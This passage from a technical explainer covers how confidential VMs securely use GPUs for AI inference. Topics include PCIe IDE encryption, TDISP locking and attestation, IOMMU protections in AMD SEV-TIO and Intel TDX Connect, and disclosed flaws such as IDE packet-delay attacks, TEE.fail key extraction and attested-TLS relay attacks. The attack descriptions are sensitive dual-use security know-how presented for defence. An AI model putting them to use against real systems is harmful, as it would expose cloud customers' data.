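Long-running streams need fresh keys. The security manager can load a second set while the first is in use, and the K bit in each packet shows which set the sender used. The two ports can then change keys without stopping traffic.

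### What a protected packet contains

IDE uses AES-GCM, which NVIDIA's driver also uses to encrypt bounce buffers. According to the chip-design company Cadence, the key is 256 bits long and the authentication code is 96 bits. An attacker has a one in 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) chance of guessing a code correctly. Several packets can share one code, which saves bandwidth.

Sender and receiver each keep a count of the packets in a class and use that count in the encryption. Suppose a tap records the GPU's write number 500 and sends it again after write number 620. The receiver checks it as number 621, so the authentication code doesn't match. The same check catches a missing packet, because the two counts then differ by one for every later packet.

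Separate counters are necessary because PCI Express lets writes overtake reads to prevent deadlock, but they can't detect reordering between classes. For example, the GPU might write a result to memory and then answer a register read with "finished". If an attacker delivered the answer before the write, the guest would fetch an old value from memory. IDE therefore adds a count of earlier writes to packets in the other two classes, so the receiver can tell when one has overtaken a write.

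Each packet also has a T bit, which marks it as part of a confidential VM's protected traffic. According to an Intel talk at KVM Forum (2022), both the device and the host's translation hardware use this bit to control access. When the hypervisor writes to a GPU register, the packet has T = 0, and the GPU can reject it if the register belongs to a virtual function that a confidential VM is using. When that virtual function reads the user's prompt, it sets T = 1. Nobody on the link can change the bit, because the authentication code covers it.

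The host still relies on the requester ID to determine which confidential VM a packet belongs to, because the T bit doesn't identify the VM. The ID is now much stronger evidence because it is protected by keys that only one authenticated card holds. The host must also check that the ID belongs to the stream it came through. Otherwise, another card with its own valid stream could send a packet with T = 1 and the requester ID 01:00.1.

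Encryption doesn't cover the whole packet, since switches need part of the header to deliver it:

| Part of the packet | What an observer on the link sees |
|---|---|
| Packet type, length and requester ID | Readable |
| Stream number, K bit and T bit | Readable |
| Memory address | Readable by default; partly encrypted with an optional feature |
| Byte-enable bits, which select bytes within the first and last words | Readable by default; encrypted with the same feature |
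| Data | Encrypted |

Partial header encryption, an optional feature, encrypts part of the header but leaves the fields that switches need for routing in plaintext. A read request carries no data, so without this feature an observer can read all of it, including the address. The authentication code still protects plaintext header fields from tampering.

### Three attacks on the link

An engineer with a PCI Express analyser can still record the 140 gigabytes of weights as they load, but only as ciphertext. Replaying or altering packets makes the authentication check fail. The stream then becomes insecure and stops carrying protected traffic. Linux treats this like a disconnected link, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Trusted Execution Environment Security Manager (TSM)* page. An attacker who can inject packets can therefore take the GPU offline.

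A malicious switch is in a stronger position because all the traffic passes through it. On a selective stream, it sees the headers and the ciphertext, and it can deliver a packet to the wrong card, though that card lacks the keys to decrypt it. Solomon points out that two ports expecting a direct connection will fail to establish a link stream if someone has inserted a switch between them. But a switch that was part of the original design and holds link stream keys can read everything. A switch can also delay packets, which turned out to be harder to defend against.

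The impersonating device has more options:

- It can copy the GPU's requester ID and certificates. It then fails the challenge, because it doesn't have the private key.
- It can forward the challenge to a genuine GPU in another machine and return that GPU's signature. This passes the challenge but gains nothing, because the key exchange produces a secret that only the genuine GPU knows. The impostor never gets the IDE keys.
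- It can be a genuine GPU with altered firmware. SPDM authenticates it correctly and IDE encrypts its traffic correctly. Only the measurements can reveal the problem, provided that the attacker can't make the firmware report false ones.
- It can use a private key that someone has extracted from a real GPU. Neither SPDM nor IDE can detect this. DMTF strongly recommends a unique key for every device, which at least keeps one stolen key from being shared by a whole product line.

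### What IDE leaves open

An observer can count packets, read their lengths and note when they pass. If the software serving a language model moves a conversation's key-value cache to main memory, the amount of data reveals the conversation's length. For the model in the earlier example, 3.3 gigabytes corresponds to about 10,000 tokens. Regular small transfers after each step could also show how fast the model is generating text and when an answer ends. The observer learns none of the words this way, and heavy traffic from many users would make these patterns harder to detect. Software could hide more by padding transfers or sending dummy ones, but this would use some extra bandwidth.

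IDE also protects data only between the two ports. The GPU decrypts each packet on arrival, and its own protections must then secure the data. At the other end, the root port decrypts packets before the IOMMU checks them, and the processor's memory encryption protects what reaches main memory. IDE doesn't cover NVLink traffic between GPUs. It will encrypt a harmful request from an authenticated device, because it doesn't restrict which memory a device can reach.

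### The flaws disclosed in December 2025

On December 9, 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published three in the IDE specification itself. The notice, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), credits four researchers, all of whom work for Intel. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaws' names:

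| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612, Forbidden IDE Reordering | The receiver will notice packets in a forbidden order | The receiver uses stale data |
| CVE-2025-9613, Completion Timeout Redirection | A reply that misses its deadline will never arrive | The receiver accepts an old reply as the answer to a new request |
| CVE-2025-9614, Delayed Posted Redirection | No old writes are left when a device changes owner | A write from the previous owner's session takes effect in the new one |

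The first flaw concerns the ordering protection described above. According to AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025), the specification gave too little guidance on packet order and on keeping request tags unique, so a receiving port might lack a check it needed.

The second involves the request tag, a number that a device puts in each read request and the reply repeats. Suppose the GPU sends a read with tag 5 for one customer, and a malicious switch holds back the reply. The first read eventually times out, and the GPU reuses tag 5 for a second read, perhaps for another customer. The switch then releases the first reply. Its encryption is valid and its tag matches, so the GPU may accept it as the answer to the second read. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) describes the same sequence. The counters don't necessarily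 help, because they detect repeated and missing packets but not late ones.

The third can occur when the host reassigns 01:00.1 from one confidential VM to another. Unless the two ports change their keys and clear out old packets in between, a delayed write from the first VM's session can arrive during the second's.

The CERT Coordination Center says an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCI Express interface, and describes the damage as a loss of integrity. AMD also lists a loss of confidentiality for the second and third flaws. Intel (2025) describes the attacker as privileged system software carrying out a highly complex attack, which suggests that special equipment isn't always necessary.

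AMD and Intel both rate all three flaws at 1.8 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system, and Intel also gives 3.0 under version 3.1. Spain's cybersecurity institute lists higher scores under version 3, with 5.1 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) and 6.5 in both *CVE-2025-9613* (2025) and *CVE-2025-9614* (2025). As with AMD's IOMMU flaws, the vendors' scores are low partly because the attacker needs access that a hostile hypervisor or operator already has. A better reason for less concern is that the attack is difficult, since the attacker has to delay particular packets for the right length of time without being able to read their data.

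PCI-SIG, the group that maintains PCI Express, drafted a change called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" (TLP is the standard's term for a packet). It planned to include the change in versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the specification, and manufacturers can also apply it to version 5 systems. Intel published separate guidance for each flaw. For the third flaw, it also recommended the first production release of TDX Connect, which it expected with version 2.1 of the TDX Module.

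When the notice came out, AMD and Intel had confirmed that the flaws affected them. AMD believed that its EPYC 9005 processors might be affected, and Intel named Xeon 6 models. NVIDIA, Dell and two other companies reported that they were not affected. The notice listed the status of the other 19 organisations, including Arm and the largest cloud providers, as unknown.

Customers can't easily check for these flaws themselves. The CERT Coordination Center warns that software may not notice an attack because IDE works below the operating system. A guest has to rely on the firmware versions that the processor and the GPU report, and on the manufacturers' statements about which versions contain the fix.

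## Locking, checking and accepting a device

Authentication and link encryption don't stop the hypervisor from misconfiguring a genuine GPU. The hypervisor created virtual function 01:00.1, chose the addresses where its registers appear, and may be able to load different firmware onto the card. To protect the guest, TDISP has the GPU lock its configuration first. The guest then checks that configuration before giving the GPU access to private memory.

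### Who does what

Intel (2023), in a guide for device makers, describes five roles in version 1.0 of TDISP:

| Role | In the running example | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Host security manager (TSM) | AMD's Secure Processor or Intel's TDX Module | Enforces the rules on the host and sends commands to the GPU |
| Device security manager (DSM) | Trusted firmware and hardware in the GPU | Enforces the rules in the GPU and keeps its interfaces apart |
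| Device interface (TDI) | Virtual function 01:00.1 | Does the guest's work |
| Confidential VM | The guest that runs the language model | Checks the GPU, then accepts or rejects it |
| Hypervisor | Untrusted host software | Assigns resources, and attaches and detaches interfaces |

The GPU has one device security manager, but each interface has its own state. Function 01:00.1 can be in use by one customer while 01:00.2 is still unassigned. A guest may accept several interfaces, but each interface can belong to only one guest at a time.

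The two security managers exchange TDISP commands through the same SPDM session that carried the IDE keys. The main commands lock an interface, fetch a report on its configuration, start it, stop it and read its state. The hypervisor requests most of these commands, because it manages the machine's resources, but it can't forge one without the session keys.

### The four states

| State | What may change | DMA | What ends the state |
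|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Anything | Ordinary DMA only, with no access to private memory | A lock command |
| Locked | Nothing that affects security | None | A start command, a stop command or an error |
| Run | Nothing that affects security | Allowed, with the T bit set and through the interface's IDE stream | A stop command or an error |
| Error | No change can restore access until the interface has returned to Unlocked | None | A stop command, or the device's own reset once it has cleared the guest's data |

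An unlocked interface works like any other assigned device, so the host can still give it to a virtual machine that doesn't support TDISP.

The hypervisor can send configuration requests to the GPU in all four states, because TDISP doesn't require these requests to travel through the encrypted stream. Once the interface is locked, the GPU must either keep security-relevant settings read-only or enter the Error state when someone changes one.

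Register access has stricter rules. In the Run state, the GPU accepts a request to a protected register only if it has the T bit set, arrives through the IDE stream bound to that interface, and falls within the stream's address range. This rules out requests from the hypervisor. In the Locked and Error states, the GPU rejects all requests to these registers, including the guest's.

A device can also have unprotected registers, which the host can access in any device state, so the guest must not write secrets to them. Interrupts, the signals a device sends to alert the processor, may be unprotected too, because protecting them is optional. A cautious driver that receives an interrupt signaling completed work therefore checks that the work is complete.

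An interface enters the Error state if it is reset, if its requester ID or register addresses change, if its IDE stream or the SPDM session fails, or if it receives corrupted data that it can't recover. Resetting 01:00.1 affects only that function, but in Intel's example, resetting the physical function 01:00.0, which the host controls, puts every interface on the card into Error and shuts down the IDE stream. The host can therefore deny service to all the GPU's customers at once.

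When an error occurs, the GPU must stop work immediately, but it doesn't have to notify the guest, because the hypervisor could block or delay the message. A guest that reads a register of a failed interface usually gets all 1s. Intel advises manufacturers to design registers so that this value always indicates a fault, and the guest can then query the interface's state to confirm it.

Intel's guide also tells manufacturers not to reuse the tag of an unanswered read once the interface leaves the Error state. Otherwise a late reply could cause the same problem as Completion Timeout Redirection, the IDE flaw described earlier.

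### Binding the GPU, step by step

The host security manager has opened an SPDM session with the card and set up its IDE stream. The remaining steps apply only to function 01:00.1. They follow Intel's guide and Intel (2025), a draft specification of the calls between a guest and the hypervisor.

1. The hypervisor chooses addresses for the interface's registers. It can prepare the DMA mappings now or wait until the guest is ready to accept them.
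2. The hypervisor asks the host security manager to lock the interface. The GPU freezes the configuration and ties the interface to its IDE stream.
3. The guest obtains the GPU's certificates and measurements and checks them against its policy.
4. The guest obtains the interface report and checks that the registers appear where they should in its own address space.
5. The guest tells the TDX Module that it accepts the register pages and the DMA settings.
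6. The guest authorises the start with the TDX Module, then asks the hypervisor to trigger it. Afterwards it reads the interface's state from the TDX Module, because the hypervisor's word that the GPU has started is worth nothing.
7. The GPU can now read the user's prompt directly from guest page 0x12345, without a bounce buffer.
8. When the guest has finished, the hypervisor has the host security manager send a stop command. The GPU wipes the guest's data and returns the interface to Unlocked.

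AMD has changed the order of some of these steps. In its 2023 white paper, the guest checks the GPU while the interface is locked. In AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025), a technical preview, a single bind command moves the interface through Locked and then into Run before the guest has accepted anything. Host hardware blocks the GPU from accessing private memory, and the guest from accessing the GPU's registers, until the guest approves each kind of access.

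The configuration stays frozen in the Run state, so the guest can check it just as well there. But on an AMD machine, the Run state doesn't mean that the guest has accepted the GPU.

Unbinding doesn't require the guest's cooperation, because the guest may have crashed. AMD's unbind command also works if the GPU has stopped responding or been removed from the machine. A GPU that is still present has to wipe the weights, prompts and key-value cache that the guest left in its memory before another customer can use the interface. The guest can confirm that the interface has returned to Unlocked, but it has to trust that the GPU's firmware wiped the memory.

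### What goes wrong if the check comes first

Suppose the guest checked the GPU before the interface was locked. A malicious hypervisor could then do the following:

1. It sets up 01:00.1 correctly and loads the latest firmware.
2. It waits while the guest reads the evidence and approves the GPU.
3. Before the guest grants access, it moves the registers, turns on a debugging feature or loads older firmware with a known flaw.
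4. The guest opens its private memory to a device whose configuration it has never seen.

All the evidence in step 2 was genuine, but it was out of date by step 4. If the lock comes first, the changes in step 3 either have no effect or put the interface into the Error state, where it can't use DMA.

A similar attack works if the measurements were taken before the interface was locked. The host can request measurements at any time after the SPDM session opens, so it could collect good ones, change the GPU's configuration and then lock the interface. AMD's firmware therefore gives the guest a freshness flag, which is 1 only if the firmware fetched the measurements after the lock, but a guest that ignores the flag is still vulnerable.

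### Register pages in the wrong order

The hypervisor also decides where the GPU's registers appear in the guest's memory. Suppose 01:00.1 has two pages of registers. The first holds the addresses of command queues, and the second contains reset controls. If the hypervisor maps the pages in reverse order, the driver changes a reset control when it tries to set a queue address.

Encryption doesn't help here, because the write reaches the right GPU through the right stream.

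The interface report lets the guest detect this, as well as gaps between the pages or a substituted device. It lists the register ranges and their security attributes, which the guest compares with what it finds in its own address space. On an AMD machine, the guest then sends the Secure Processor each range's number, expected address and length. The Secure Processor checks the mapping before it marks the pages as valid. This mark protects the register pages from later remapping, as it does for ordinary private pages.

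HIX, a 2019 research design for using a GPU from an SGX enclave, dealt with the same problem by freezing PCI Express routing so that the operating system couldn't redirect the GPU's register addresses. *SoK* (2022), a survey of hardware for trusted execution, explains that HIX also kept extra records of memory mappings and checked them whenever an enclave tried to access a device. The survey calls this a logical trusted path because it relies on access checks instead of encryption. Such a path can block a hostile operating system but not an attacker who taps the bus. TDISP freezes the configuration in a similar way and uses IDE to protect the link.

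### The three pieces of evidence

| Evidence | What it tells the guest | A problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Who made the GPU and which key it holds | A counterfeit card |
| Device measurements | Which firmware and settings the GPU is using | Outdated firmware |
| Interface report | How the hypervisor has set up 01:00.1 | Sensitive registers that the host can reach |

The certificate chain and the measurements describe the whole card, while the interface report covers a single function. The report gives the register ranges and shows whether the GPU accepts firmware updates while in use, attaches process IDs to its DMA requests, and has Address Translation Services (ATS) turned on.

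In Intel's guide, the TDX Module checks some of these fields itself. It rejects an interface that uses process IDs or ATS, which blocks the method the Thunderclap device used to reach all of memory. It also rejects a GPU that handles addresses of fewer than 52 bits, because the GPU could treat two addresses that differ only in the missing bits as the same location. It leaves the register ranges and the firmware-update setting for the guest to check.

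The guest, not the processor, decides whether a device is trustworthy. AMD's firmware doesn't validate the device's certificate chain. It opens the SPDM session using the key in the last certificate and leaves the guest to check whether that key belongs to a real manufacturer. A guest that skipped this check could accept a counterfeit card with a self-generated chain. Intel's host security manager verifies the signatures in the chain, but the guest still applies its own policy.

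The guest can check the device's evidence itself, using the manufacturer's root certificate and a list of approved firmware hashes, or pass the evidence to a remote verifier. Either way, the checker needs reference values to compare with the measurements. Intel recommends that manufacturers publish these values and suggests accepting only firmware that matches the latest list.

The hypervisor delivers the evidence, so the guest also has to check it for tampering. The guest hashes each piece it receives and checks that the result matches the host security manager's hash, which reaches the guest through a protected channel.

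AMD's firmware doesn't request signed measurements from the GPU, because the measurements arrive through the encrypted SPDM session. The guest can rely on that session, but an outside verifier wasn't part of it, so it needs the guest or AMD's firmware to confirm that the measurements are authentic.

### Tying the GPU's evidence to the guest's

Before a key server releases the key to the model's weights, it must verify that a particular guest is using a particular GPU, as well as that each is genuine. Trikalinou (2025), a security engineer at Microsoft, pointed out in a conference talk that TDISP has no standard way to show that a device report and a platform report come from the same confidential VM. An attacker could replay an old device report alongside the report of a VM that doesn't have the device, and the server would release a secret it should have withheld. Trikalinou proposed using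 storage in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that protects keys and records which software a machine has started, to fix this.

AMD's 2025 specification has its own solution for AMD processors. The firmware produces a record that links the GPU's evidence to the guest, and signs it:

signature = Sign(K, H(certificate), H(measurements), H(interface report), report ID)

H is the SHA-384 hash function, and K is the key the processor uses to sign guests' attestation reports. The report ID identifies the guest and also appears in the guest's attestation report. The firmware issues the record only if the interface is bound to that guest.

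The key server can then check the whole chain:

1. It verifies the guest's attestation report and notes the report ID.
2. It verifies the signature on the device record and confirms that the record contains the same ID.
3. It hashes the certificate, measurements and interface report it has received and compares the results with the hashes in the record.
4. It decides whether the contents are acceptable, for example whether the firmware is recent enough.

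A device record made for a different guest fails the second step, and evidence from a different GPU fails the third. The record contains a counter but no random number from the server, so an old record for the same guest would still pass after the GPU had been detached. The server would have to query the guest, which it has already verified, to find out whether the GPU is still attached.

NVIDIA runs a remote service that also checks both the GPU and the virtual machine. Each Blackwell GPU contains a private signing key, fused into the chip during manufacturing, that software and firmware can't read. The service compares the GPU's signed report and the AMD or Intel measurements of the virtual machine with known good values. The customer releases model keys only after the check succeeds. The check usually runs once at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests.

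### What accepting a device means

Until the guest accepts the GPU, it has to trust only the processor and the host security manager. After that, it also has to trust the GPU's whole device security manager, even if it uses only one of the card's functions. The same device security manager serves the customer using function 01:00.2, so a flaw in its firmware could let that customer reach the first guest's data.

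The evidence identifies the firmware but doesn't show that it works correctly. A genuine GPU with approved firmware can still have an undiscovered bug. Measurements taken at startup wouldn't necessarily reveal an attack like GPUBreach, described earlier, because the attack doesn't have to replace the GPU's firmware.

TDISP also lets manufacturers decide whether a GPU with its own memory protects the guest's data there from alteration, though the GPU must keep that data secret. A customer who needs protection from alteration has to check whether a particular GPU provides it. Debugging features must not weaken security, and Intel recommends that the device report when they are on.

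### Updating firmware on a GPU in use

Normally the host detaches a device, updates its firmware and attaches it again. On an AI server, the guest would then have to reload the model, all 140 gigabytes of it in the earlier example. Intel's design therefore lets some devices update while they stay attached. Two settings control this, one in SPDM and one in TDISP:

| SPDM session after an update | TDISP setting | Result |
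|---|---|---|
| Must end | Updates allowed | An update ends the session, which puts the card's bound interfaces into Error |
| May continue | Updates allowed | The GPU can update at any time and may keep its interfaces running |
| Either | Updates forbidden | The GPU refuses updates while the interface is in Locked or Run |

The hypervisor chooses both settings, but the guest can see them in the evidence and reject the GPU if it disagrees.

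A device that updates its firmware while in use must give the firmware a security version number and refuse any update with a lower one. This stops the hypervisor from restoring a version with a known flaw, if the manufacturer raised the number when it fixed the flaw. After an update, the guest can request new evidence, with a random number in the request so that the hypervisor can't return old results. The measurements may change, but the certificate for the device's permanent key must stay the same.

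Between the update and the new check, the GPU has access to private memory while running firmware that the guest hasn't approved. A guest can avoid this by requiring the setting that forbids updates. But all the functions on a card share its firmware, so one guest that requires this setting blocks updates for every guest using the card. The hypervisor would have to detach that guest from the GPU to install an urgent security fix.

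### Stolen attestation keys

All of these checks depend on the processor's attestation key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from servers with DDR5 memory, the current standard. They inserted a probe between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the attack worked against Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, even on fully updated machines.

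According to SC Media, the weakness is that the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats and gradually work out secrets from the pattern.

Anyone with the key can sign false evidence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, says the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also used stolen keys to run AI workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

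In such an attack, the GPU can be genuine and its evidence correct, but the claim that a protected virtual machine is using the GPU is false. AMD's device record wouldn't prevent this, because the processor signs that record with the same key it uses for the guest's attestation report. An attacker with that key could forge both and give them matching IDs.

Intel and AMD consider this kind of physical attack out of scope and don't plan to release fixes. According to the forum post, Intel can't repair the memory encryption with a microcode update. For now, customers have to consider who can physically open the server, and attestation reports don't include that information.

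*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a method, Data Center Execution Assurance, that would supply some of that information. It combines a confidential VM's attestation with TPM evidence to tie the VM to a location. The paper proves in a formal model that this resists proxy attacks, in which one machine presents another's evidence. A customer could then insist on a data centre with good physical security, but would have to trust its operator to keep attackers away from the memory bus.

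### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

A second group of attacks leaves the keys alone and targets the customer's connection to the guest. Many services use attested TLS, which adds attestation evidence to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The customer's software checks the evidence while the connection is being set up. Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, shows in slides for a standards meeting how an attacker can relay that evidence:

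1. The customer connects to what looks like the confidential VM, but the attacker's machine answers.
2. The attacker forwards the customer's random number to a genuine confidential VM.
3. The genuine VM returns valid evidence containing that number, and the attacker passes it on.
4. The customer accepts the evidence and sends a secret, such as the key to a model's weights, through the connection to the attacker.

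The random number proves that the evidence is new, but not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection. An Internet-Draft published through the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists this mechanism as the one used in Meta's system for private AI processing.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Sardar's team analysed seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection and that none prevented relaying. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. *TLS and TEEs*, an article about the affected product Cocos AI, also names Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium.

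A later IETF draft (2026) records how some of those affected responded in July 2026: the consortium's vulnerable code was archived on July 22, a vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn by its authors the next day, and Edgeless Systems published a security advisory on July 29.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the findings but objects to headlines saying that confidential computing is broken. Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, argues that the flaw affects one way of binding attestation to a connection and that its own products already use a safer one. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but its narrower description of the flaw fits the attack, which doesn't break the processor or forge any evidence.

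The problem extends beyond a few faulty products. Sardar concludes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that attestation during connection setup may not be enough on its own to protect the data that follows. The proposed replacement attests after setup, and its formal analysis was still under way when Sardar described it.

These relay attacks exploit the connection between the guest and the customer. They don't break the binding between the GPU and the guest, because the SPDM session resists relaying and AMD's device record ties the GPU to one guest. But an attacker could relay the guest's report and the device record together, and every signature and ID in them would be correct. A key server could limit the damage by encrypting the key to the model weights so that only the attested guest can decrypt it, whichever machine receives the message.

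## How the IOMMU admits an accepted device to private memory

Once the guest has accepted the GPU, the host's hardware must let 01:00.1 access private memory while keeping other devices out. The hypervisor still writes the ordinary device table and second-stage page tables, so an entry in those tables can't be enough to grant access.

Each design therefore puts part of the IOMMU's configuration under the control of a component that the guest trusts. That component determines which confidential VM a device acts for and prevents the hypervisor from redirecting the device to the wrong pages. Old translations must also be removed from the IOMMU's cache when access ends, and the guest can't rely on the hypervisor to do this.

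AMD still uses the hypervisor's page tables but checks the memory addresses they map to. Intel gives trusted requests a separate set of tables that the hypervisor can't write to.

### AMD SEV-TIO: a second device table

SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O) extends SEV-SNP to devices that support TDISP. It adds a Secure Device Table, which AMD describes as an array with one entry for each requester ID. Only the AMD Secure Processor configures this table. According to a proposed Linux patch to *iommufd* (Kardashevskiy, 2025), the entries are in private memory that the host operating system can't access.

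The GPU's virtual function, 01:00.1, uses entry 257, the same number as in the earlier example. The entry might contain these values, which are invented apart from the guest number:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | 7 | The confidential VM the GPU acts for |
| Privilege level | 2 | The level inside that guest whose permissions the GPU gets |
| Paging mode | First stage on | The IOMMU uses the guest's own page table |
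| Guest page table | 0x23000 | Where that table starts |

SEV-SNP divides each guest into four privilege levels, from 0 (the most powerful) to 3 (the least). For each page, the RMP records what each level may do. A guest could run a small security monitor at level 0 and its operating system at level 2. A GPU with level 2 permissions then couldn't change the pages reserved for the monitor.

The guest chooses the privilege level and page-table settings for the GPU and sends them to the Secure Processor in a cryptographically protected message, which AMD's firmware specification calls "SDTE Write". The GPU can't use private memory until the Secure Processor has written the secure device table entry (SDTE).

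The hypervisor keeps its ordinary device table, which in AMD's 2023 design still gives the location of the second-stage page tables. The later Linux patch, *iommufd*, moves most of the ordinary entry to the secure one, including the domain ID, which the IOMMU uses to label cached translations. If the hypervisor could give two devices the same ID, one device might be able to use translations cached for the other.

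### One DMA write, allowed and refused

Suppose the GPU has generated part of its reply and writes 64 bytes to I/O virtual address 0x40002A40, reusing the buffer that held the prompt.

1. The GPU sends the write through its IDE stream with T = 1. The root port decrypts the packet and checks its authentication code.
2. The IOMMU reads secure entry 257 and finds that the device acts for guest 7 at privilege level 2.
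3. The guest's first-stage table leads to guest page 0x12345, and the hypervisor's second-stage table leads from there to host page 0x9F3C7.
4. The IOMMU reads RMP entry 0x9F3C7. The page belongs to guest 7 at guest page 0x12345, the guest has validated it, and level 2 may write to it.
5. The write goes ahead, and the memory hardware encrypts the data with the guest's key.

The fourth step is the same check that a processor core makes when it runs guest 7.

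Suppose the hypervisor tries the same write with its network card, 02:00.0, which no guest has accepted. It gives the card a page table that leads to host page 0x9F3C7. The IOMMU finds no guest for the card in the Secure Device Table, so it applies the ordinary SEV-SNP rule for devices and stops the translation.

The RMP check also limits what the hypervisor can do by changing the second-stage table that an accepted GPU uses:

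| Attempt | Why the check fails |
|---|---|
| Virtual function 01:00.2, bound to guest 9, writes to host page 0x9F3C7 | The page belongs to guest 7 |
| The hypervisor maps guest page 0x12345 to another private page of guest 7 | The RMP lists that page under a different guest page number |
| The hypervisor maps guest page 0x12345 to a page of its own to capture the reply | A private write must go to a page that belongs to guest 7 |

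The hypervisor can still remove the mapping, in which case the write fails and the guest loses the use of its GPU. The guest also depends on the IOMMU applying the RMP check in every case, and the flaws described in AMD's earlier advisories show that this is hard to get right.

SEV-TIO similarly protects the guest's access to the GPU's registers by mapping them as private memory, so the processor consults the RMP when the guest uses them. The guest needs the Secure Processor to validate register pages because the PVALIDATE instruction works only for ordinary data pages.

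### Invalidation without the hypervisor

Suppose the driver finishes with the buffer at 0x40002000 and removes its mapping from the guest's first-stage table. The operating system later stores an encryption key on the same private page. The IOTLB may still contain the old translation, so the guest has to tell the IOMMU to discard it.

Normally the hypervisor intercepts a guest's IOMMU commands and submits them on its behalf. A malicious hypervisor could report success without submitting the commands. The GPU could then continue to read or overwrite the page that now holds the key. The RMP wouldn't prevent this, because the page still belongs to guest 7 and the GPU still acts for guest 7.

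SEV-TIO therefore requires the guest to use a virtual IOMMU (vIOMMU), a hardware interface with its own command buffer and logs. The guest puts invalidation commands directly in the buffer without involving the hypervisor. AMD developed the vIOMMU to make IOMMU access faster for guests, but a confidential VM needs it for security.

The guest reaches the vIOMMU through register pages that the hypervisor assigns. The guest must first confirm that these pages belong to the real vIOMMU, using a binding process similar to the one for the GPU. Otherwise the hypervisor could supply an imitation that accepted commands but ignored them.

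### Intel TDX Connect: separate tables for trusted requests

TDX Connect adds trusted devices to Intel TDX. In the June 2025 version of its architecture specification, Intel (2025) separates trusted and untrusted DMA at the IOMMU. The root port decrypts each packet and passes the T bit on, and the IOMMU uses that bit to choose a set of tables:

| | Untrusted request (T = 0) | Trusted request (T = 1) |
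|---|---|---|
| Who manages the IOMMU tables | The hypervisor | The TDX Module |
| Second-stage page table | Chosen by the hypervisor | The guest's protected table |
| Memory encryption key number | Shared | The guest's private number |
| Invalidation queue | The hypervisor's | The TDX Module's |

To support this, the IOMMU has a second register for the location of its top-level table and a second invalidation queue. Only the TDX Module can write this register and the queue's registers.

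The hypervisor decides when to turn on TDX Connect for each IOMMU. Until then, it can configure the IOMMU and discover the attached devices as usual. Once TDX Connect is on, the TDX Module restricts the hypervisor's control over the IOMMU's registers and over the root port's IDE, routing and access-control settings. To regain full control, for example to reinitialise a faulty link, the hypervisor must first unbind every interface and disconnect every TDISP device. The restrictions begin before a device can use private memory. Duan (2026) notes in *x86/virt/tdx*, a proposed Linux patch, that the trusted IOMMU must be set up before the host can use SPDM and IDE.

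The hardware labels each entry in the IOMMU's caches with the kind of request that created it, so that trusted and untrusted translations don't get mixed up. The TDX Module also reserves the top bit of every domain ID for itself. *iommu/vt-d* (Lu, 2026) applies this restriction in Linux. With 16-bit IDs, it leaves the hypervisor 32,768 of 65,536, which is still ample for most servers.

### One page table for the processor and the device

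Under TDX, the Secure EPT, a protected second-stage table, maps a guest's private pages to host memory. The TDX Module controls this table, and the processor uses it whenever the guest runs. When the guest accepts a device, the TDX Module links the device's entry in the trusted IOMMU tables to the same Secure EPT. For example, guest page 0x12345 then maps to host page 0x9F3C7 for both the processor and an accepted GPU, and the hypervisor can't redirect one without the other.

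The hypervisor prepares the link, but the TDX Module marks it as "pending" until the guest accepts it. The module treats register pages the same way. The TDX Module also keeps a record for each device interface, indexed by its bus, device and function number, to prevent the hypervisor from binding one interface to two guests.

If the GPU then writes its reply with T = 1, the IOMMU follows the TDX Module's tables and the write reaches private memory. A write from the hypervisor's network card has T = 0, so the IOMMU follows the hypervisor's tables and the write uses a shared key number. If those tables point to host page 0x9F3C7, the guest detects the corruption when it next reads the line, as in TDX without trusted devices. If the network card set T = 1, the IOMMU would use the TDX Module's tables, which contain no accepted entry for the card.

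In Intel's design, the GPU sends guest physical addresses, and its page table covers all of the guest's private memory. An accepted GPU with a flaw like the one GPUBreach exploited could therefore damage any part of that memory. AMD's design lets the guest restrict the GPU with a first-stage table. This might not stop a similar attack, because GPUBreach did its damage through memory that the driver had deliberately made accessible to the GPU.

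An Intel guest can further limit the memory the GPU can reach by dividing itself into smaller virtual machines, a feature called TD partitioning. The main virtual machine can assign the GPU to one of the others, and the GPU then uses only that machine's page table. The main virtual machine can later reassign the GPU without taking it out of the Run state, which the host can't do.

Intel has relaxed its restrictions on Address Translation Services. Its 2023 guide ruled out any interface that had the feature turned on. Under the 2025 specification, the TDX Module may allow it for devices built into the processor, but may refuse it for external devices unless the machine has a suitable access-control mechanism.

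### Taking memory back under TDX Connect

A processor can pause a program while the hypervisor brings back a missing page, but many devices can't wait for a page in the middle of a transfer. Hypervisors therefore usually "pin" the memory of any virtual machine with a directly assigned device, leaving all its pages in place. TDX Connect enforces this. The hypervisor can't block a guest's mapped pages while the guest has a trusted device, and it can't bind a device while any of those pages are blocked.

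The guest can release individual pages, for example to turn private memory into shared memory. The hypervisor must then prove that no cached translation still leads to the page. Suppose a guest uses two GPUs behind different IOMMUs:

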